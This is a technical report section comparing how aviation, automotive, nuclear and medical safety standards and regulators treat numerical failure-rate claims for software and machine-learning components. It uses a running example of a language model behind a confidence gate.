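In an invented example, a manufacturer accepts one injury in 10⁸ hours of driving from misread signs. Another road user is in the way in one of ten misreadings, the driver fails to react in one of five such cases, and half of the resulting collisions injure someone. Then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1%, of misreadings cause an injury, so the permitted rate of misreadings is 10⁻⁶ an hour. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence takes three million hours of driving without a misreading. A test fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need 300 days.

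This target is 100 times looser than the limit on injuries, and that factor depends entirely on the three assumed shares. If drivers relied on the system and failed to react half the time, the permitted rate would fall to 4 × 10⁻⁷ and the test would take 750 days. IEC 61508 allows similar reasoning when engineers choose the SIL, but ISO 21448 applies it directly to errors not caused by a fault.

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) connects these standards to machine learning. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish sooner than a full standard. It explains how to apply ISO 26262 when developing an AI system and how that work fits into the safety activities for the whole vehicle. Developers derive requirements for the AI system from the vehicle's safety goals, and these requirements may include an error rate. Like ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 lets the manufacturer set the rate,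 so an assessor of a gated language model in a car would examine the reasoning behind the rate as well as the test results.

### The dispute over software failure rates

Safety engineers disagree about whether to assign failure rates to software. Littlewood showed that uncertainty about future inputs is enough to define such a rate, which weakens the objection that it has no meaning. A stronger objection is that nobody can prove a rate low enough to be useful. Butler and Finelli's calculations support this for aircraft, and IEC makes the same point for industry when it states that systematic failures cannot in general be quantified.

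Failure-rate figures can also mislead. Ladkin and Littlewood warned about developers simply entering their operating hours into the formula. The resulting figure looks as reliable in a report as the measured failure rate of a relay. An engineer who only follows development rules avoids giving that impression.

Ladkin and Littlewood reply that the number exists whether or not anyone states it. A SIL limits the failure rate of the whole function, and the function fails when its software fails. In the earlier example, the hardware used 5 × 10⁻⁶ of the 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures that SIL 1 permits per hour, so at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ remained for the software. Whoever signs the SIL 1 claim accepts that figure. Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that IEC 61508 does not require a demonstration that the software meets it. They know of very few cases where anyone has demonstrated this adequately, and think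 that doing so should be routine.

The case for accepting development evidence in place of a numerical failure rate depends largely on whether good development practice produces low failure rates. For conventional software, engineers can cite decades of use as evidence that it does, although Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini thought in 2014 that the link still needed to be tested by experiment. Language models have no comparable record in safety functions, and the existing rules were not written for them, so the case is much weaker for a language model than for the program in a pressure switch.

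A measured rate can be useful even if it falls far short of a SIL. A test of 30,000 realistic messages with no dangerous errors cannot support SIL 1, but the designer of a checker can use the test's upper confidence limit, about 53 dangerous errors a year, to judge how often the checker may have to act. Without this figure, the hazard analysis would have no estimate. To prevent misuse, the plant should state the model version, message source and confidence level next to the figure, and keep it separate from any claim of systematic capability.

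The model's rate of dangerous errors can change which limits apply to the checker. If wrong permits arose less than once a year, the checker would count as a low-demand function, and SIL 1 would allow it to fail on almost one demand in ten. To show at 95% confidence that wrong permits are this rare, the team would need about 1.6 million messages without a dangerous error. Without that evidence, the checker has to meet the hourly limits.

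## Presenting the claim to aviation, nuclear and medical authorities

Under IEC 61508, software can pass an assessment without a measured failure rate, and the same is true of conventional software in aircraft. Britain's nuclear regulator puts more weight on testing for a failure rate, and medical regulators look at how well a device performs on patient data. Evidence that satisfies one of these authorities may therefore be of little use to another.

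### Why DO-178C levels carry no failure rate

Aircraft designers begin with failure conditions, which are effects on the whole aircraft and the people in it. They grade each condition by its worst credible effect and set an upper limit on its probability. They then use fault trees, diagrams of how component failures combine, to divide that limit among the components.

DO-178C, the standard that American and European authorities accept for airborne software, uses the grade to determine a development assurance level (DAL) but does not use the number. The last column of the table shows how many messages a component would have to handle without a dangerous error to demonstrate each limit at 95% confidence, assuming 60 messages per flight hour. DO-178C does not require such a test.

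| Worst effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Clean messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: discomfort or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D | 180,000 |
| Major: significantly reduced safety margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 18 million |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 1.8 billion |
| Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 180 billion |

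The level determines how much development work is required. At level C, for example, tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Pai (2025) writes in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the guidelines "intentionally avoid concepts of quantitative reliability or failure probability". They are meant to give enough confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. Reading level C as a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ would be a mistake, as would reading systematic capability under IEC 61508 as a failure rate.

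According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the aircraft-level calculation usually includes only the reliability of the software's inputs and of the hardware that runs it, and leaves out the software's own errors. For example, if an aircraft needs only one of two computers, and each fails independently once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. That figure does not include a design error in a program that both computers run, which could stop them together. Engineers look for such shared causes in a separate analysis and change the architecture to limit their effects.

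This approach relies on methods that work poorly for neural networks. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, gives test coverage as an example. Every neuron takes some part in processing every input, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. For a language model, a test using the message "pump OK" might run nearly all the code without showing anything about how the model interprets "interlock still bridged".

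### Dividing an aircraft target

Pai expects regulators to give machine learning components a numerical objective as well as an assurance level. Existing guidance does not explain how to turn such an objective into an accuracy requirement, so Pai works through an example.

A neural network detects "No Entry" signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft and warns the crew. The pilots are still responsible for seeing the signs, so losing the warning is a minor failure condition with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The fault tree allows the network to cause 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed warnings per flight. An aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

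The network receives 12 images of each sign and conventional software counts the detections, so the system can tolerate some misses. Suppose the software needs six detections to confirm a sign, and the network misses the sign in 10% of images. If the misses were independent, the system would fail to confirm about one sign in 20,000, four times better than the objective. But if glare caused the misses and always affected all 12 images of a sign, the system would fail to confirm one sign in ten.

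Pai defines the network's failure probability as Ray and Thakkar define a program's. The definition would also suit a language model, but the message reader has no equivalent of the 12 images. A technician writes each note once, and running the model on it 12 times adds no information. The limit on missed notes therefore applies to a single reading, unless a sensor or a person supplies separate evidence.

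### Quantitative claims in EASA's Concept Paper

EASA's *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02 (March 2024), is not binding, but EASA can refer to it in certification projects. Level 1 covers systems that assist a person. Level 2 covers systems that can also decide and act, but the person can intervene in every decision or action.

Like DO-178C, EASA starts from the position that nobody quantifies the reliability of conventional software. For machine learning, however, it asks developers to choose metrics that let them estimate the probability of each relevant failure mode. Where the safety assessment is quantitative, those estimates must be conservative. EASA points out that such caution is not new, because failure data for ordinary components are often imprecise too.

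One permitted source is the out-of-sample error, the error rate on new data. Developers can estimate it from the in-sample error, measured on the data they already have, and the generalisation gap:

out-of-sample error ≤ in-sample error + bound on the generalisation gap

The in-sample error has to reflect the hazard. For the message reader, this means counting wrong permits but not wrong blocks or misspelt names. EASA also requires margins to allow for the gap and warns that these errors are averages. The rate on emergency notes could therefore be far higher than the estimate.

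According to a footnote in the guidance, relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs further investigation. The guidance therefore offers a possible way to arrive at a number, but not an agreed method.

EASA says that a machine learning application may estimate the uncertainty of its outputs, and that these estimates can feed monitoring functions, which contribute to the safety case. A gate that uses confidence scores is one such function. The developer must also detect inputs outside the conditions for which the component was designed, which EASA considers much harder for language and images than for simple tables of data. A high confidence score would not meet this requirement, because a model can assign one to a kind of message that was absent from its training data.

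If a design relies on two independent components, the developer should check that their errors are uncorrelated, which would often not be true of two language models.

EASA will at first accept machine learning only at development assurance level (DAL) C or D. For air traffic systems, which have their own scales, it excludes machine learning from software assurance levels (SWAL) 1 and 2 and assurance levels (AL) 1 to 3. Developers may not lower the assurance level of an item inside the machine learning component. EASA intends to revisit these limits as it gains experience.

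After approval, the developer still has to record data in service, set limits for its metrics and use them to check that the design assumptions hold. For a message reader, one such assumption would be the share of messages that are emergency notes.

### The nine steps applied to a gated language model

Issue 02 gives a nine-step example of how to derive safety requirements. Suppose an aircraft version of the message reader receives 60 messages per flight hour, permits or blocks an automatic action, and makes errors at the same rates as before. If a wrong permit is a major failure condition, its limit is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, the same number as the SIL 1 ceiling. The table assumes a test of 30,000 messages in which the model makes 60 dangerous errors and the gate stops them all.

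| Step | Result for the message reader |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe inputs, outputs and conventional processing | Text goes in, "permit" or "block" comes out, and the gate is conventional software |
| 2. List the failure modes | Wrong permit, wrong block, late answer |
| 3. Choose metrics and provisional limits | At most 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ accepted wrong permits per message |
| 4. Convert the model's metrics into a failure probability | 60 in 30,000, or 0.2% of messages |
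| 5. Bound the generalisation gap and set margins | The upper limit at 95% confidence is 0.25% |
| 6. Convert the metrics again, with margins | 0.15 wrong permits per flight hour before the gate |
| 7. Show how post-processing changes the probability | **Stalls:** the test cannot show that the gate stops enough errors |
| 8. Study where errors are high and reduce them | A person can read notes with unknown abbreviations, but confident errors may have no visible pattern |
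| 9. Derive the safety requirements | The system needs an independent check |

The method works well for the model alone, because the model's error rate is high enough that 30,000 messages are enough for a conservative estimate. At step 7, the gate must reduce 0.15 wrong permits per flight hour to 10⁻⁵, so it can miss at most one in 15,000. The gate stopped all 60 wrong permits, but this shows only that it misses fewer than one in 20.

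Testing the model and gate as one component does not solve this, because the upper limit on the failure rate that 30,000 clean messages support is still 600 times too high. Step 9 would therefore have to require an independent check.

Step 5 also depends on how the developer bounds the generalisation gap. EASA allows either an evaluation on separate data, as in the table, or a calculation based on the complexity of the model. The simplest calculation of the second kind is

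gap ≤ √((ln H + ln(2 ÷ δ)) ÷ 2m)

where H is the number of different models that training could have produced, m is the number of independent training examples, and δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. A small language model with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible versions, so ln H is about 11 billion. Guaranteeing a gap below even ten percentage points would take about 550 billion labelled messages. Tighter bounds exist, but a separate test is far more practical for a model of this size.

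Issue 02 covers machine learning, including deep learning, but leaves large language models to later issues. The nine steps therefore show what a language model would have to satisfy under EASA's reasoning, but EASA does not yet offer them as a route to approval.

### EASA's later texts on generative models

EASA has since moved from guidance towards rules and widened the range of techniques it covers.

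| Text | Date | Position on generative models |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Left to later issues |
| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | A later extension |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | In scope, with strict limits on criticality |

NPA 2025-07 is a notice of proposed amendment, the draft EASA publishes before making a rule. It responds to the EU's AI Act and sets out general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and that EASA expects to extend it to generative models. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that comments on the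 first proposal closed in March 2026 but that EASA's responses were still outstanding in September. The first proposal therefore does not yet give a language model a route to approval.

Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which can operate without a person present. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about its opening chapters, says that the proposal explicitly includes large language models. Developers could use off-the-shelf models if they evaluated performance carefully and kept to strict limits on criticality. The post also says that the general aim is to bound and manage uncertainty, because nobody can check every behaviour of such a system.

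The draft would also give credit for a "net safety benefit". According to mefby, a system shown to make operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. For the message reader, this might reduce the development evidence required from DAL C to DAL D, but the lower level would not show that the component makes fewer dangerous errors.

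In a paper for an Asia-Pacific conference in September, EASA (2026) suggested questions for authorities to ask, including how the validation evidence links to the safety assessment. It also said that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but otherwise needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. A maintenance organisation could therefore use an unqualified language model to summarise notes if an engineer checked every summary against the original. Checking only the summaries with low confidence scores would not be enough, because the organisation would still rely on the unchecked ones.

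Some developers avoid an automatic permit. Ryan describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker, Kairós, says the pilot remains the decision-maker. Leaving the decision to the pilot can reduce the severity of an error, but only if the pilot has enough time and information to notice it.

Research on gates for aviation models is also at an early stage. *AviationLMM* (2026) proposes a model that combines text with other kinds of aviation data. The paper lists calibrated uncertainty, and reject options that pass a case to a person, as future work.

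### ED-324/ARP6983 and the FAA

The aviation industry is writing a standard for machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Like DO-178C, it comes from a joint international committee, so that one set of evidence might satisfy both European and US authorities. SAE International and EUROCAE presented the draft in August 2025 and gave June 2026 as the target date. EUROCAE's page on the responsible working group, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

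The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Most language models do not fit this description because they first learn by predicting the next token in unlabelled text, and many then go through reinforcement learning. The committee plans to consider reinforcement learning in a second issue.

The August 2025 draft permitted levels up to DAL C, AL 3 and SWAL 2. EASA's Issue 02 initially excludes AL 3 and SWAL 2, so an air traffic system could meet the draft standard and EASA would still not accept it.

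The draft keeps part of the DO-178C tradition by treating a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, while the hardware that runs it can fail randomly. Yet the presentation also equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and accepted error. These ideas are compatible if the requirement itself includes an error rate. For example, if the requirement for a message reader allowed one dangerous error in six million messages, a reader that met that limit could be called "correct", though the label would be only as convincing as the test used to support it.

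The FAA has approached the problem through individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, describe a Collins project that used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes. A conventional but slower algorithm could already do this task. A pilot decides whether to follow each recommendation, so the function needed only DAL D. Collins submitted the network's design, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed in an "issue paper" on how such evidence could show compliance.

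The FAA is concerned that ED-324 concentrates on the development process instead of evaluating the finished model. It has told industry that it expects requirements based on six characteristics, followed by evidence that the deployed system meets them. Two of the six are close to a failure-rate claim. "Expected error" is a statistical measure of the model's prediction error, and "level of confidence" is a quantitative assessment of how good the output is. The others are precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data.

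This kind of measured evidence is more practical for minor failure conditions. If a wrong permit had only a minor effect, showing that the system meets the limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour would require 180,000 messages without a failure. One site handling 60 messages an hour would produce that many in about four months. But the model would make 360 dangerous errors in such a test. If 5% of them had high confidence scores, as in the running example, about 18 would pass the gate and the test would fail.

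The UK Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025) also says that developers must define performance targets for AI components in their operating context and demonstrate that the components meet them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk. The safety case should include the uncertainty in any risk figures.

### Nuclear protection systems in Britain

A nuclear protection system shuts down a reactor when its sensors detect a dangerous condition. It acts rarely, so its target is a PFD.

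Under the *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities*, inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expect the argument for a computer-based safety system to have two parts. The first is "production excellence", which means that the developer followed good standards from specification to final testing. The second is "independent confidence-building measures", which are checks of the finished system by people who did not develop it and can include statistical testing.

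In such a test, engineers simulate many demands, such as a burst coolant pipe, in the proportions they expect at the plant. They start each simulation from a known state and check that the system responds correctly. Demonstrating a PFD of 10⁻³ with 99% confidence takes 4,603 demands without a failure. The test supports the development evidence but does not replace it, so a system with a perfect test record and no proper specification would still have a weak case.

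Suppose a gated language model had to recognise rare messages that call for a shutdown, and missed 0.2% of them. It would have a 40% chance of passing the 459 demands needed to claim a PFD of 10⁻² at 99% confidence, and about a one in 10,000 chance of passing the test for a PFD of 10⁻³. Even if it passed the first test, an inspector would still ask about production excellence, but nobody can trace a model's weights to a specification.

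The regulator also limits claims about common cause failures, in which one cause disables several parts at once. The best figure it considers reasonable for a simple system is one failure in 100,000 demands, which is also the figure Littlewood and Rushby use for causes common to two channels. For a complex or novel system, it may expect one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. Adding identical copies of software therefore cannot justify a much lower PFD.

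A language model is complex and novel, so an inspector using the same scale would probably start from one failure in 1,000 at best. A stronger claim for the plant would need a different kind of protection alongside the model, such as the hard-wired system at Sizewell B.

A report on AI by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lists indeterminate model behaviour, data, testing and control of updates among the characteristics that affect assurance. It also discusses automated and human supervision. A confidence gate that refers low-confidence outputs to a person uses both, so the operator would have to justify the human supervisor's reliability as well as the gate's threshold.

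### Medical devices

Medical device makers assess risk under ISO 14971, which defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. A common way to estimate the probability is

probability of harm = probability of a hazardous situation × probability that it leads to harm

Suppose a language model reads prescription notes and a pump then releases the dose. In a realistic test of 30,000 notes, the model and its gate release no wrong doses, so the upper limit on the wrong-dose rate is one in 10,000 notes at 95% confidence. If one wrong dose in 20 harms the patient, the upper limit on harm is one in 200,000 notes. For a device that reads 1,000 notes a day, that limit is almost two injured patients a year.

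Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, taking account of regulations and the state of the art. It may also have to weigh the remaining risk against the device's benefits. The same failure rate could therefore be acceptable in a device that provides the only available treatment but unacceptable in one that only reduces a nurse's typing.

Manufacturers usually follow IEC 62304 for the software itself. Under this standard, they assign the software a safety class, which determines how strict the development process must be. They must assume that the software will fail, with a probability of 1, so the class depends on how severe the harm could be and on protection outside the software. In the example, the measured limit of one wrong dose in 10,000 would not lower the class. A separate mechanical limit on the dose could lower the class, because it would protect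 the patient even if the model's output was wrong.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises both standards and reviews measured performance, but it does not set a general failure rate for AI. For a scanner that detects tumours, for instance, the manufacturer might report the share of tumours it finds and the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags. These figures can support approval for a stated use, but to derive a probability of harm from them, the manufacturer must also estimate what happens to patients after an error.

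In 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. According to a summary by Blue Goat Cyber, which advises device makers, the information for users would have to include performance for relevant groups of patients, known limitations, failure modes, and how and when the model changes. If a device uses a model from an outside supplier, the device description includes the supplier. The manufacturer of a gated device would also have to retest the threshold after each update from that supplier.

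This testing is harder when a model can give different outputs for the same input. Suppose a model gives a wrong dose in one in 50 runs on the same note. A single run would have a 2% chance of finding the fault, and it would take about 150 runs to have a 95% chance. Tests on many different notes would still be needed.

In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, which gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to risk assessment for machine learning (ISO, 2026). It supplements ISO 14971 but does not replace it, so the manufacturer still has to decide what probability of harm is acceptable and defend that choice.

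### What each authority accepts

The table compares the position of each authority or standard on numerical claims. A permitted level does not mean that a language model has reached it.

| Authority or standard | Is a number accepted for the software? | Evidence | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, conventional avionics | No | Development records, reviews and tests | Level A, with no failure rate |
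| EASA, Issue 02 | Yes, where the safety assessment is quantitative | Conservative metrics and out-of-sample error with margins | DAL C at first; language models left to later issues |
| ED-324/ARP6983, 2025 draft | Yes, as a performance requirement | Controlled development and measured performance | DAL C, AL 3 or SWAL 2; labelled training data only |
| FAA | Case by case | Expected error, confidence and other measurements of the deployed model | DAL D in the Collins project |
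| UK Military Aviation Authority | Yes, as a performance target | A demonstration with confidence that matches the risk | Depends on the risk |
| UK nuclear regulator | Yes, with limits | Good development and independent checks, including statistical tests | For common cause failures, 10⁻⁵ per demand if simple; 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³ if complex or novel |
| FDA, with ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 | Yes for device performance; software classification assumes failure | Performance data and a risk assessment | No general numerical limit; depends on use, harm and benefit |
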